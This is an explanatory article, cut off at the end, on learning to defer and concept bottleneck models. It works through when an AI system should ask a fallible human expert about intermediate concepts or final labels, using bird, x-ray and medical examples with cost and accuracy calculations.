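# Deferring to Imperfect Experts: When an AI Should Ask a Human About Concepts and About Final Decisions

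## What does it mean to defer a concept or a final decision to a human?

Deferral means that a machine-learning model hands some of its decisions to a person instead of making them itself. Mozannar and Sontag (2020), in *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert*, give the example of moderating online platforms, where an algorithm filters out posts that are easy to recognise as inappropriate and human moderators screen the rest. Researchers call the person who receives the deferred cases the expert, although in some studies the expert is another model. Experts make mistakes, so handing a case over does not guarantee a right answer, and the results depend a good deal on which cases the system hands over and to whom.

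Some models make more than one decision that could be deferred to a human. For example, a model that identifies birds from photographs can first predict simpler features, such as whether the wing is striped or the bill is cone-shaped, and then predict the species. Each of these features is a concept, an intermediate property of the input that a person can understand. The species is the final label, the decision the system is built to make. A person could help with either the concepts or the final label, but they require different knowledge.

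### The concept bottleneck model

A model that works in these two stages is called a concept bottleneck model. Versions of the idea existed by 2009, for recognising faces and animals, but neural networks that predicted the answer directly from pixels soon became more accurate. *Concept Bottleneck Models* (Koh, Nguyen et al., 2020) revived the design and gave a simple way to turn an ordinary network into a concept bottleneck model.

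The recipe composes two functions. The first, *g*, takes the photograph *x* and returns a predicted value for every concept. The second, *f*, takes those values and returns the final label, so the whole prediction is *f*(*g*(*x*)). The bottleneck is that *f* receives only those values, so the model labels a bird a sparrow based only on the listed features.

Koh and colleagues tried this on 11,788 photographs of 200 bird species, with 112 yes-or-no concepts such as wing colour and beak shape. Their models got about 3 percent of the concepts wrong. Even an error rate of 3.4 percent means nearly four wrong concepts in the average photograph. The models got between 20 and 24 percent of the species wrong, depending on the training method, compared with 17.5 percent for an ordinary network without concepts. On a second task, grading arthritis from knee x-rays, the bottleneck did not reduce accuracy.

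The two stages can be trained independently, sequentially or jointly. In independent training, the first stage learns to predict concepts from photographs, and the second learns to predict species from the *true* concept values. The second stage receives predicted values only once the system is in use. In sequential training, the second stage learns from the first stage's predictions. In joint training, both learn together under one objective, a weighted sum of concept errors and species errors. Joint training gave the best species accuracy on the birds, but *What's in the Bottle?* (Knab, Steinmann and colleagues, 2026), a survey of more than 100 papers on these models, describes a drawback called leakage. The concept values can carry information beyond their stated meaning, so that a value of 0.7 for "striped wing" no longer means only that the wing is probably striped.

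### Interventions, and what they take for granted

The main attraction of the design, apart from being readable, is that a person can correct it. Suppose the model has predicted that a sparrow's bill is not cone-shaped, but a birdwatcher can see that it is. She overwrites that one value, the second stage runs again, and the species prediction may change. This correction is called an intervention, and it needs no retraining. Unlike an intervention in a causal experiment, it changes only a number inside the model and nothing about the bird.

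Interventions can help a lot. On the knee x-rays, where grades run from 0 to 3, Koh and colleagues found that correcting two of the ten concepts cut the typical error from above 0.4 to about 0.3. On the birds, it took several corrections to see a large gain, partly because the researchers chose which features to correct at random. Independently trained models benefited most. On the x-rays, they did slightly worse than the others without interventions but better once a person had replaced every concept, probably because their second stage had learned from true values.

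All of this assumes that the human knows when to step in and is always right. *Deferring Concept Bottleneck Models* (Pugnana, Massidda and colleagues, 2025) calls both assumptions unrealistic.

The first assumption requires a lot of attention, because someone has to look through the predictions for 112 concepts in each photograph to notice the one bad value.

The second is easy to overlook because most experiments assume it. Koh and colleagues did not test with real birdwatchers. They simulated an oracle expert, which supplies the correct value of any concept on request, and said that their bird results were optimistic for this reason. In the x-ray experiment, the oracle's "true" values came mostly from a single radiologist's reading. Six years later, Knab and colleagues still find few systematic evaluations of interventions with real users.

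*Human Uncertainty in Concept-Based AI Systems* (Collins, Raman and colleagues, 2023) collected answers from real people. The researchers showed 89 crowdworkers two bird photographs each and had them describe 28 groups of features, stating how sure they were. The workers made errors, and they tended to overstate high probabilities and understate low ones. When the researchers fed these answers to a trained model, some turned a wrong species prediction into a right one and others did the reverse. The workers were not ornithologists, and the researchers had deliberately favoured photographs that the models got wrong. But even an expert can't be certain what colour a bird's back is when it is out of view.

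### "Ask the expert" as one more answer

Deferral drops both assumptions. In Mozannar and Sontag's formulation, "ask the expert" is an additional class, so a model that chooses among 200 species has 201 possible outputs, and one that answers yes or no about a striped wing has three. The model computes a score for each output. If "ask the expert" scores at least as high as every ordinary answer, the question goes to the expert, whose reply stands even if it is wrong.

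A deferral policy is the rule that determines whether the model or a human expert answers each input. Learning to defer means training the model and its policy on past cases that include both the expert's answer and the correct one. The policy should defer when the expert is more likely than the model to be right. Older systems instead abstain when their confidence is low. They apply a fixed penalty for abstaining or limit how often it can happen, without considering who will handle the case afterwards.

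Deferral differs from intervention in who starts the exchange. In an intervention, the birdwatcher overwrites a prediction she disagrees with, and the model does not estimate whether she is likely to be right. Under deferral, the system chooses the questions and she answers only those. Pugnana and colleagues argue that methods that wait for the expert to trigger a correction have difficulty adapting to what a particular expert is good at.

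In *Learning to Receive Help*, Espinosa Zarlenga, Weller and colleagues (2023) built a model that learns which concept to ask a human about next. During training, it imitates an ideal policy that always picks the concept whose true value would most raise the probability of the right species. The human therefore doesn't need to know when to step in. The model treats every reply as correct, though, so its policy estimates how useful a true answer would be but not whether this person will give one.

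The model built by Pugnana and colleagues can defer each concept and the species separately. Given a photograph of a Nelson's sharp-tailed sparrow standing in grass, it deferred five of the 112 concepts to a simulated expert. It made sense to ask about these five, because blades of grass cover part of the underparts, the bill is not clearly a cone, and the back is barely visible. Without the expert, the model would have got some of the five wrong and then named the wrong species. With the expert's answers, it named the right one. Correct values for all 112 concepts would have made it even more confident, but would have required 107 more questions.

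### Counting what deferral gains and costs

Suppose a system receives 100 bird photographs and defers the species on 30 of them to a human expert. The system answers the other 70 itself and gets 63 right. The expert gets 24 of the 30 right.

Coverage is the share of decisions that the model makes itself, here 70 percent. Expert accuracy on the deferred photographs is 24 out of 30, or 80 percent. Team accuracy is the share of all decisions that the model or the expert gets right, here 63 plus 24 out of 100, or 87 percent.

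Whether 87 percent is good depends on how the model and the expert would each have scored alone. Suppose the model would have got 15 of the 30 deferred photographs right, and the expert would have got 58 of the other 70 right. Then the model alone would score 78 percent and the expert alone 82 percent. The team scores higher than either because each answers the photographs on which the other is weaker.

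Answering questions takes the expert's time, so each question carries a penalty λ, called the deferral cost, on a scale where the penalty for a wrong answer is 1. The total penalty for a decision the model makes is therefore 0 if the model is right and 1 if it is wrong, while the total for a deferred decision is λ if the expert is right and 1 + λ if the expert is wrong. At λ = 0.1, the three arrangements compare as follows.

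| Who answers | Correct out of 100 | Questions to the expert | Errors plus deferral cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model alone | 78 | 0 | 22 + 0 = 22 |
| Expert alone | 82 | 100 | 18 + 10 = 28 |
| Team | 87 | 30 | 13 + 3 = 16 |

At this value of λ, the expert alone is the worst choice, despite being more accurate than the model. The team's 30 questions prevent nine errors, so the team and the model alone do equally well at λ = 0.3, and above that the model would do better never to ask.

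This expert is right on 82 percent of all photographs but on only 80 percent of the ones the system hands over, and only the second figure counts towards the team's score. A person's accuracy also changes over time. In *Learning to Defer under Expert Drift*, Mou, Wynn and Nalisnick (2026) point out that most work on learning to defer treats accuracy as fixed. They cite a study of 197 radiologists reading mammograms whose specificity (the share of healthy cases they correctly cleared) fell from about 83 percent in the early morning to 72 percent in the late morning.

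A system that can defer on both concepts and final labels needs a separate coverage measure for each. If it asks about five of 112 concepts in each of the 100 photographs, it makes 10,700 of 11,200 concept decisions itself, so its concept coverage is about 95.5 percent. Its final-label coverage might still be 70 percent, or any other value. Neither measure accounts for the difference in human effort between the two kinds of question. Pugnana and colleagues apply the same penalty, λ, to both kinds, but they concede that this may be impractical because a concept should be easier for a person to supply.

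The last term, completeness, applies to the set of concepts, which is complete if it contains enough information to determine the final label. Suppose ten of the 100 photographs show two species, five of each, that agree on every listed concept. Even if experts correct every concept value, the second stage must give all ten the same answer, so it can label at most 95 photographs correctly. Someone who can tell the two species apart by looking at the photograph can improve on that, provided the system asks for the species itself. Pugnana and colleagues had this problem with a set of everyday images whose 16 concepts could not separate deer from cats.

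### Good at what?

A single accuracy figure is not enough when an expert can be asked about both concepts and final decisions. The expert may be good at both, only at concepts, only at final decisions, or at neither. "Good" here means more accurate than the model on the same question. An expert who is right 60 percent of the time is worth asking when the model is right 40 percent of the time, but not when it is right 90 percent of the time.

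An expert may be good at both concepts and final labels. Then the main reason not to ask about everything is the cost.

An expert may be good only at concepts. Many people can see that a wing is red but can't choose among 200 species, and Koh and colleagues had such users in mind when they proposed correcting concepts. Deferring the choice of species to such a person would waste a question or do harm.

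An expert may instead be good only at final labels. A practised birder might recognise a species from its general look but fill in a 112-item checklist carelessly. Pugnana and colleagues simulated a similar expert for their bird experiments, who gave noisy answers about the concepts and perfect answers about the species.

Finally, an expert may be good at neither, because they are inexperienced or the photograph shows too little. A sound policy would then leave nearly everything to the model.

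### Two kinds of wrong label

So far we have considered only the expert's mistakes. But the reference answers used to judge the expert also come from people, so they can be wrong too.

Mou and colleagues write *y* for the true label and *m* for the expert's answer. A mistake in *m* does harm if the deployed system accepts it, but in the training data it is useful because the policy learns from it where this expert goes wrong. A mistake in *y* has no such benefit, because it trains the predictor on a wrong answer and gives the policy a wrong label to compare with the expert's answer.

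The bird photographs show how such mistakes arise. According to Koh and colleagues, each concept annotation came from a single crowdworker who was not a birding expert, and workers disagreed over such things as whether a belly was red or reddish-brown. The researchers therefore took a majority vote within each species, so if more than half of the crows in the data have black wings, all crows are labeled as having them. The vote removes a lot of noise, but it also produces a wrong label wherever a bird differs from most of its species, as females and young birds often do. If the label for a species is "black wings" and the photograph shows a brown-winged juvenile, an expert who correctly answers "brown" is marked wrong. A policy that learns from enough such cases will stop asking her about wings.

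Later research has studied noisy reference answers directly. *An Analysis of Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) proposes a training method that makes the models less sensitive to them. It also proposes that, once a model is in use, only the concepts about which it is most uncertain be corrected. Separating the two kinds of error after the fact is harder. Collins and colleagues scored their 89 crowdworkers against species averages from the original annotations, which they considered a suitable approximation but not definitive truth. When they checked by hand, they found genuine mistakes, but some of the apparent error was detail that the workers had seen in the photograph and the reference answers had left out.

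## When does handing a decision to a fallible expert help?

For any one photograph, a system can give the model's answer or ask the expert. Let *M*(*x*) be the chance that the model's answer to input *x* is right, and *H*(*x*) the chance that the human expert's answer is right. A wrong answer costs 1, so the expected penalty is 1 − *M*(*x*) if the model answers. If the expert answers, it is λ + 1 − *H*(*x*), because the question itself costs λ. Asking is therefore cheaper when

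λ + 1 − *H*(*x*) < 1 − *M*(*x*), or equivalently *H*(*x*) − λ > *M*(*x*).

The system should defer when the expert's chance of being right on this input, minus the penalty λ for deferring, exceeds the model's chance. Suppose the expert has an 85 percent chance of being right and the model has a 70 percent chance. If λ is 0.1, the system should ask the expert, because 0.75 is more than 0.70, but if λ is 0.2, it should give the model's answer, because 0.65 is less than 0.70.

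The total penalty is a sum over cases, and asking about one photograph does not change the penalty for another, so following the rule in each case also gives the lowest total. Mozannar and Sontag proved this for questions that carry no penalty, and Jitkrittum, Gupta and colleagues (2023), in *When Does Confidence-Based Cascade Deferral Suffice?*, added a penalty for asking. They studied cascades, in which a small model passes some inputs to a larger one, so the "expert" is the larger model. They also showed that a wrong choice increases the average penalty by the gap between the two sides of the inequality. If the comparison is 0.71 against 0.70, the increase is only 0.01, so a system can misjudge close calls without much harm.

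*H*(*x*) is the expert's chance of being right given the information the *system* has. The expert may have more information, and *Who Should Predict?* (Mozannar, Lang and colleagues, 2023) allows for this. For example, a radiologist reading a chest x-ray might know something about the patient that the image does not show. *H*(*x*) is then the radiologist's average chance of being right across all patients whose x-rays look like this one.

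The expert's time is often the main constraint. *Human-AI Collaboration in Decision-Making* (Leitão, Saleiro and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of fraud analysts who can review perhaps 5 percent of purchases. The rule still works if the system ranks cases by *H*(*x*) − *M*(*x*) and defers from the top until time runs out or the gap is too small to justify asking. Suppose the model has a 55 percent chance of being right on case A and the expert 60 percent, while on case B the model has 70 percent and the expert 95 percent. If there is time for only one question, it should be about B, even though the model is less reliable on A, because asking raises the chance of a correct decision by 25 percentage points on B and only 5 on A.

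With several experts, the system compares the model with the expert most likely to be right on this input. *When More Experts Hurt* (Liu, Cao and colleagues, 2026) points out that adding an expert therefore can't, in principle, lower the best achievable accuracy, but it also reports that training can go wrong when there are many experts.

### Three experts with the same average

The rule does not use average accuracy. To see why, suppose a model is right on 99 percent of the easy half of cases and 71 percent of the hard half, which is 85 percent overall. Suppose also that the system can tell which half a case belongs to but nothing more, and that asking a question carries no penalty.

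An expert who is right on 80 percent of both easy and hard cases is less accurate overall than the model, which averages 85 percent. But she is better on the hard half, where the model is right 71 percent of the time. If she decides the hard cases and the model decides the easy ones, the team is right on 99 percent of the easy cases and 80 percent of the hard ones, or 89.5 percent overall.

Suppose another expert also averages 80 percent, but is right on 95 percent of the easy cases and 65 percent of the hard ones. Handing over the hard half lowers the team's accuracy to 82 percent, three points below the model alone. Handing over the easy half would also lower accuracy, because the model is right on 99 percent of those cases, so the system should never consult this expert.

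A third expert has the opposite pattern, with 65 percent on the cases that are easy for the model and 95 percent on the ones that are hard for it.

| Expert's accuracy on the easy half | On the hard half | Average | Team accuracy if the expert takes the hard half |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 80% | 80% | 89.5% |
| 95% | 65% | 80% | 82% |
| 65% | 95% | 80% | 97% |

The model alone scores 85 percent, so experts with the same average accuracy can raise the score by 12 points or lower it by 3. Under this policy, only the expert's accuracy on the hard half affects the result. An expert who guessed at random on yes-or-no questions in the easy half and was right on 80 percent of the hard half would average only 65 percent, but would still raise the team's score to 89.5 percent.

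The deferral cost can change whether asking an expert helps. At λ = 0.1, the first expert's 80 percent accuracy on the hard half counts as 0.70 after subtracting the cost, against the model's 0.71, so the system should stop asking this expert. The totals over 100 cases also favor the model alone. It makes 15 errors, for a penalty of 15, while the team makes 10.5 errors and asks 50 questions, for a penalty of 10.5 + 5 = 15.5. The third expert would still be well worth asking, at 0.85 against 0.71.

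### Why low confidence is not a sufficient reason to ask

A simpler policy is to defer whenever the model's confidence is low, as the older abstaining systems do. Leitão and colleagues trace it to work by C. K. Chow in 1970. With a fixed penalty *c* for abstaining, Chow's reject rule lets the model answer only if its chance of being right is at least 1 − *c*. (The name is not used consistently. Soen, Thobaben and colleagues (2026), in *Density-Ratio Losses for Post-Hoc Learning to Defer*, call the full comparison with the expert "Chow's rule".)

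The reject rule is right when the expert is equally reliable on every input, because *H*(*x*) is then a constant, and comparing it with *M*(*x*) amounts to checking whether the model's confidence falls below a fixed threshold. For the expert who is 80 percent accurate on every input, that threshold is 80 percent minus λ. The rule is also right for an oracle expert, whose *H*(*x*) is always 100 percent.

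Deferring based on the model's confidence fails when the model and the expert make mistakes on the same cases. With a confidence threshold of 80 percent, the policy sends the hard half of the cases to each of the three experts in the table, including the one who lowers the team's accuracy, because the model's confidence doesn't measure how accurate each expert is.

*Predict Responsibly* (Madras, Pitassi and Zemel, 2017) illustrates this with skin cancer. A model that is poor at detecting melanomas without pigment learns to pass any suspected case to a doctor. But if the doctor is even worse at detecting them, the model should answer despite its low confidence and leave the doctor's time for illnesses that the doctor recognises well.

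They changed the reject rule by replacing the fixed penalty with the loss that the decision-maker actually incurs on each case. They proved that the two training objectives are the same if this loss is constant. To test a case where the loss varies, they trained a model on records of criminal defendants to predict who would reoffend, and simulated a judge with access to one extra fact about each person. They flipped the judge's predictions with 30 percent probability for defendants below the mean age, which made the judge less accurate overall than the model.

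The best deferring systems still beat both the judge and the model. They deferred more often on older defendants, for whom the judge was reliable, than on younger ones. With the fixed penalty, passing on the first 10 percent of cases improved accuracy little more than passing on the last 10 percent. With learning to defer, roughly the first 40 percent improved accuracy. The policy needed the defendant's record because the model's score alone would not identify the cases where the judge was unreliable. The extra fact also gave away the answer for some defendants, so the experiment is better evidence that the policy adapts than of how much a real judge would add.

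*The Algorithmic Automation Problem* (Raghu, Blumer and colleagues, 2019) compared an algorithm with real doctors at deciding from photographs of the retina whether a patient had diabetic eye disease serious enough to need a specialist. The algorithm was wrong on about 4 percent of images and the doctors on about 5.5 percent. However, the doctors were less likely to be wrong than the algorithm on about 5 percent of the images, so automating every decision may not be best.

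The researchers trained two more networks, one to estimate the doctors' chance of error on each image and one to estimate the algorithm's. They ranked the images by the difference between the two estimates and gave the doctors the images on which doctors had the greatest relative advantage. The error rate fell to about 3.5 percent. Choosing the right images accounted for only part of the drop. The doctors also had fewer to grade, so each image could receive several opinions.

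Ranking by the algorithm's uncertainty alone also beat both the doctors and the algorithm, though by less. This simpler policy may be enough where human errors are spread fairly evenly. The gains were much larger when the researchers ranked images by the doctors' and the algorithm's actual error rates, which nobody would have in practice. They concluded that better predictions of who will make a mistake might improve the combined system more than further small improvements in diagnosis.

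Jitkrittum and colleagues varied how specialised the expert was. Their small model classified all kinds of images, and the expert was a larger model trained on every dog image plus a varying share of the other images. When the expert trained on all the images, deferring whenever the small model had low confidence worked about as well as comparing the two models' confidence. When it trained on only 2 or 4 percent of the other images, deferring on low confidence sent it non-dog images it could not classify, and comparing confidence did clearly better.

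That comparison required running both models on every image, which defeats the purpose of deferral. So the researchers also trained a small network to predict, from the first model's output alone, which images the second would do better on. This recovered some of the advantage, especially when the system deferred only a few images. But when the larger model had seen 8 percent of the non-dog images, its strengths were harder to predict, and one version of the small network fitted its training examples closely but failed on new ones.

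If nothing in the input predicts when the expert will be wrong, the best estimate of *H*(*x*) is her average accuracy, so the optimal rule is again a confidence threshold. Knowing that an expert makes mistakes therefore helps little in choosing questions unless the system can tell something about where she makes them.

Some cases, such as the colour of a back that is out of view, are hard for everyone. Jitkrittum and colleagues created an extreme version by giving random labels to the training images in some categories. Both models then performed at chance on those categories, and the confidence policy used much of its deferral budget on them for no benefit.

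### Why both parties' confidence is still not enough

Following whichever party is more confident does not guarantee a gain, even when both are calibrated, meaning that 80 percent of the answers each gives with 80 percent confidence are right. *A No Free Lunch Theorem for Human-AI Collaboration* (Peng, Garg and Kleinberg, 2024) proves that, on yes-or-no questions, any fixed rule that uses only the two confidence levels will in some situations do worse than the less accurate party, unless the rule essentially always follows the same party.

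Calibration describes an average, so following the more confident party can still produce avoidable errors. Suppose the model gives 100 answers with 80 percent confidence and gets 20 wrong. The expert disagrees on those 20, with 70 percent confidence, and is right every time. On those photographs, *H*(*x*) is 100 percent and *M*(*x*) is zero, but following the more confident party means keeping the model's 20 wrong answers. The expert can still be calibrated, because her other answers at 70 percent confidence may be right less often.

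Complete certainty is an exception, because a calibrated expert who is 100 percent sure is right whatever the model answers. One safe arrangement is therefore to let either the expert or the model decide and have the other override only obvious mistakes. A more ambitious arrangement needs evidence about how the expert and the model behave together, such as the past cases used in learning to defer.

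### How much can a 60 percent expert add on a concept?

The rule applies both to concepts, such as whether the wing is striped, and to the final decision about the species. For a concept, the mistakes that count are those about the concept itself, whether or not they change the final label. One of the experts that Pugnana and colleagues simulated was right only 60 percent of the time.

On a yes-or-no concept, a calibrated model is always at least 50 percent confident in its answer. If it puts the chance of a striped wing at 45 percent, it answers "no" with 55 percent confidence. An expert who has a 60 percent chance of being right on any input can therefore help only where the model's confidence is between 50 and 60 percent. A deferral cost narrows this range. At λ = 0.05 the range is 50 to 55 percent, and at λ = 0.1 deferring never helps.

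This range may contain very few decisions. Suppose a calibrated model gets 3 percent of concepts wrong, about the error rate that Koh and colleagues reported for the birds. The expert would help most if all the errors came from decisions on which the model is at exactly 50 percent. Those would make up 6 percent of decisions, or about seven of the 112 concepts in each photograph. Asking about all seven would reduce the error rate from 3 percent to 2.4 percent, which is one fewer wrong concept for every ten questions. Any other distribution of the model's confidence would give a smaller reduction.

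An expert has more room to help when the task is to choose among 200 species, because the model's best guess might have only a 20 percent chance of being right. Deferring to an expert who is right 60 percent of the time would then triple that chance. An expert with 60 percent accuracy can therefore be nearly useless on a concept but very helpful on a final label.

All of this depends on the model's confidence being accurate. Raghu and colleagues note that deep neural networks are often badly calibrated, and they had to correct for this before comparing their algorithm with doctors. If a model assigns 90 percent confidence to concepts that it gets right only 55 percent of the time, the system won't defer to an expert who is right 60 percent of the time, even though the expert would be more accurate.

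### The ceiling on team accuracy

Under deferral, every final answer comes from either the model or the expert, so that answer is wrong whenever both are wrong. Team accuracy therefore cannot exceed the share of cases in which at least one of them is right.

This ceiling depends on how often the model and the expert are wrong on the same cases, which cannot be worked out from their separate accuracies alone. In the earlier example, the model is right on 99 percent of easy cases and 71 percent of hard ones, and the expert is right on 80 percent of both.

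| How the errors overlap within each half | At least one right, easy half | At least one right, hard half | Ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|
| The weaker party is never right when the stronger is wrong | 99% | 80% | 89.5% |
| The errors are independent | 99.8% | 94.2% | 97% |
| The two are never wrong together | 100% | 100% | 100% |

The optimal policy scores 89.5 percent in every row. Its input shows only whether a case is hard, so it has to treat all hard cases alike, and it does best by sending them to the expert, who is right on 80 percent of them. Reaching 94.2 percent would also require identifying the hard cases on which she is wrong and the model is right, and nothing in the input marks them.

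In general, the best policy's accuracy is the average, over all *x*, of the larger of *M*(*x*) and *H*(*x*). The ceiling is the average chance that at least one of the two is right, which is never lower than the best policy's accuracy and is usually higher. On a yes-or-no question, reaching the ceiling would require knowing who is right whenever the two disagree, which is the same as knowing the answer. Jitkrittum and colleagues use this kind of perfect policy as a benchmark, but note that it is impractical because it requires the correct label.

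The ceiling can be high even when the expert is not worth asking. The model should never ask the expert who is right on 95 percent of easy cases and 65 percent of hard ones. But if her errors are independent of the model's within each half, at least one of them is right on about 95 percent of all cases, ten points above the model's accuracy alone.

*To Ask or Not to Ask* (Pugnana, De Toni and colleagues, 2025) gives an example where accuracy is limited by how information is split between the model and the expert. A patient has one of four conditions, determined by two yes-or-no facts. The model has only the first fact, from the patient's vital signs, and the doctor uses only the second, from the patient's account of their medical history. Each can narrow the four conditions to two and must then guess, so each is right half the time. A policy that chooses between them without knowing who is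 right can't exceed 50 percent accuracy. If their guesses are independent, both are wrong for a quarter of patients, so even a policy with perfect hindsight would reach only 75 percent. A system that received the doctor's fact instead of the doctor's diagnosis could diagnose every patient correctly.

Deferring can help less when the AI and the expert make the same mistakes, and shared mistakes seem to be common. *Robust Human-AI Complementarity under Uncertainty* (2026) finds that, on forecasting questions, current AI models often do not meet the conditions on error correlation under which a human and an AI together would outperform either alone. Prompting the models to make different mistakes from people helped little.

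Similar gaps appear when the choice is between language models. Programs called routers decide which of several models should answer a question, usually before any of them has tried. *The Routing Plateau* (2026) compares 21 routing methods on five benchmarks and finds that many reach about the same accuracy, far below what perfect choices would achieve. More training data and larger networks helped only modestly. The routers learned which models were better in general but had trouble predicting which would succeed on a particular hard question.

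Part of such a gap can be luck. Suppose two models each have an independent 50 percent chance of answering a question correctly, and their answers vary between attempts. At least one will be right 75 percent of the time, but a router that must choose one beforehand can be right only 50 percent of the time. *What Does a Routing Oracle Measure Under Stochastic Decoding?* (2026) therefore distinguishes the highest accuracy a router can reach by choosing in advance from the share of questions that at least one model happens to answer correctly.

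It is unclear how much of the remaining gap a better policy could close. *Opportunity Is Not Realizability* (2026) warns that even when the ceiling is high, there may be no rule that can find the right cases in advance. It also warns that a better router may exist even if one has failed. *The Routing Plateau* suggests giving routers more than the question, such as the start of a model's answer. With a human expert, the equivalent would be to look at her answer before deciding whether to accept it, which uses up a question each time.

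## How do wrong concept answers affect the final decision, and which concepts are worth asking about?

A wrong concept value does harm only if it changes the final label. How often that happens depends on how the second stage uses the concepts, and two small examples show how widely it can vary. In both, a model or an expert supplies the values of three yes-or-no concepts and gets each one right with the same probability, *p*, independently of the others.

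Suppose the three concepts distinguish eight species, one for each combination of values. The label is then right only if all three values are right, which happens with probability *p*³. Now suppose there are only two species, one with all three features and one with none, and the second stage picks whichever matches at least two of the three values. A single wrong value no longer changes the label, so the label is right with probability *p*³ + 3*p*²(1 − *p*).

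| Accuracy on each concept | Label accuracy if all three must be right | Label accuracy if the majority decides |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 51% | 90% |
| 85% | 61% | 94% |
| 95% | 86% | 99% |

The bird photographs fall between these two examples. The models that Koh and colleagues trained got about 3 percent of concepts wrong but named the right species in 76 to 80 percent of photographs. If all 112 concepts had to be right and the errors were independent, they would have done so in only about 3 percent. They did better presumably because many features are redundant and because mistakes cluster in difficult photographs. Even with this redundancy, a single wrong concept increased species errors by 25 percent, according to *A Closer Look at the Intervention Procedure of Concept Bottleneck Models* (Shin, Jo and colleagues, 2023).

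The effect of wrong concept values also depends on the design of the second stage. *Uncertainty-Aware Concept Bottleneck Models with Enhanced Interpretability* (2025) reports a test that pushed predicted concept values to the wrong side of 0.5, at noise levels of up to 50 percent. A second stage that compared the whole list of values with a typical list for each class withstood this better than one that computed a weighted sum, probably because one mistake with a large weight can dominate a sum.

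### Asking for the concepts or for the label

In the example where all three concepts must be right, if an expert is right on 95 percent of concepts and 80 percent of final labels, the system should ask her about the concepts, because her three answers lead to the right label 86 percent of the time. If she is instead right on 80 percent of concepts and 90 percent of labels, the system should ask her for the label, because her concept answers would lead to the right label only 51 percent of the time.

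Asking about the concepts takes three questions instead of one, so a high enough deferral cost λ can make asking for the label the better choice. For the expert who is better at concepts, λ = 0.02 gives a score of 0.857 − 3 × 0.02 = 0.797 for asking about the concepts and 0.80 − 0.02 = 0.78 for asking for the label, so the system should still ask about the concepts. At λ = 0.05, the scores are 0.707 and 0.75, so it should ask for the label.

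Incomplete concepts are another reason to ask for the label. Suppose some combinations of answers fit more than one species, so that even three correct values identify the species only 90 percent of the time. If we ask the expert who is 95 percent accurate on concepts for all three values, we then get the right label 77 percent of the time, compared with 80 percent if we ask her for the label directly.

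*Measuring What Matters* (Skirzyński, Cheon and colleagues, 2026) tested the effect of a missing concept with drawings of fictional robots. The researchers chose a formula that sorts the robots into two types by their body parts, including whether the feet are pointed or flat. One model had a concept for pointed feet. Another had a separate concept for each of the six foot shapes in its training images, although the test images contained ten. On robots with the four new shapes, correcting every concept gave the first model 91 percent accuracy but the second only 77 percent, because none of the second model's concepts could record that a new kind of foot was pointed. Across all robots, the second model reached about 86 percent with every concept corrected, still below the 88 percent of an ordinary network without concepts.

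Correlated errors can make the final label more or less accurate than independent errors would. If an expert who is 80 percent accurate on each concept makes all her mistakes on the same photographs, the label is right 80 percent of the time in both of the three-concept examples. With independent errors, it is right 51 percent of the time when all three answers must be right and 90 percent when the majority decides.

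A second test by Skirzyński and colleagues shows how much correlation between mistakes can matter. Their models checked completed Sudoku grids using 27 concepts, one for whether each row, column or block contains every digit once. A grid is valid only if all 27 hold. On sharp images, the model got 97.5 percent of the concepts right. If its mistakes were independent, about half of the grids would have had at least one, but only 25 percent did. On blurrier images, it got 92.3 percent of the concepts right, and 59 percent of grids had at least one mistake, compared with the 89 percent expected under independence. The mistakes cluster because a misread digit can affect a row, a column and a block at once.

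Even with this clustering, a drop of five percentage points in concept accuracy more than doubled the share of grids with an error. One mistaken "no" makes a valid grid look invalid, but an invalid grid breaks at least two conditions, so it still looks invalid after one mistaken "yes".

### What a question is worth

The value of asking about a concept is the expected gain in final-label accuracy minus the deferral cost:

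value = (chance that the label is right after asking) − (chance that it is right now) − λ

Suppose two species differ only in the shape of the bill, and the model puts the chance of a cone-shaped bill at 60 percent. Without help, it names the right species 60 percent of the time. An expert who is right about bills 80 percent of the time raises this by 20 percentage points, so at λ = 0.1 the net benefit of asking is 0.20 − 0.10 = 0.10. Asking would not improve the model's accuracy if the expert were right only 60 percent of the time.

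A concept can be very uncertain and still not be worth asking about. If the remaining candidates all have the same back colour, an answer about the back can't help choose between them. The second stage also has to use the answer. In the robot images, the knees are too small for the model to detect, so it guesses them no better than chance. When Skirzyński and colleagues built a second stage that ignored knees, accuracy without corrections rose, but correcting every concept added only 1 to 2 points, compared with about 8 when the second stage used knees. A designer who looked only at accuracy without human help would therefore have chosen the version that gained less from corrections.

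The value of a question also depends on what else the system asks. Suppose the model is right on 85 percent of each of three concepts and the expert on 95 percent. If the label is right only when all three concepts are, replacing the model's values with the expert's one at a time raises label accuracy from 61 to 69, then 77, then 86 percent. The gains grow from about 7 points to 9 because a correct value is more useful when the others are also correct. If the label needs only a majority of the concepts to be right, the gains shrink from about 2.5 points for the first answer to 1 for the third.

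A system that evaluates one question at a time can therefore stop too early. In the all-three example with λ = 0.075, asking only the first question gains 0.072, which is less than the 0.075 penalty for asking it. Asking all three gains 0.243, which is more than the total penalty of 0.225.

### Rules for choosing the next concept

Calculating the exact value of every possible set of questions is rarely practical, so researchers use simpler scores. Shin and colleagues compared several of these scores for ranking concepts, each time asking about the highest-scoring concepts first.

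| Rule | What it favours | Passes through the second stage with 112 concepts |
|---|---|---|
| Random | Nothing in particular | 1 |
| Uncertainty | Concepts whose predicted probability is near 50 percent | 1 |
| Contribution | Concepts to which the label scores are most sensitive | 3 |
| Expected change | Concepts whose answer would shift the label probabilities most | 226 |
| Expected certainty | Concepts whose answer would make the label most certain | 226 |

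To calculate the expected change for one concept, the system runs the second stage with the concept set to "yes" and then to "no". Let *q* be the predicted probability of "yes". The score is *q* × *D*(yes) + (1 − *q*) × *D*(no), where *D* measures how far the label probabilities move from their current values (as a Kullback–Leibler divergence). Unlike the uncertainty rule, this rule gives a score of zero to a concept that has no effect on the label.

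On the birds, the simple uncertainty rule needed 12 corrections to halve the species error, while random order needed 43. With 20 corrections, the uncertainty rule reduced the error by more than 16 percent and random order by less than 4 percent. The gap was narrower when the simulated expert corrected whole groups of related features together. The uncertainty rule then needed 7 of the 28 groups, and random order needed 11.

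On photographs of skin disease, the expected-change rule did best, but its lead over random order was smaller. About 29 percent of the labels were still wrong after the researchers corrected every concept. They also ranked concepts by how far each prediction was from the truth. This worked very well, but no deployed system could do it because it requires knowing the correct answers.

The same number of questions also helped more when the system could divide them unevenly among a batch of photographs. Some photographs need no help, so giving each one an equal share wastes questions.

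Chauhan, Tiwari and colleagues (2022), in *Interactive Concept Bottleneck Models*, combine three considerations in one score:

score = α × uncertainty + β × influence on the label − γ × cost of asking

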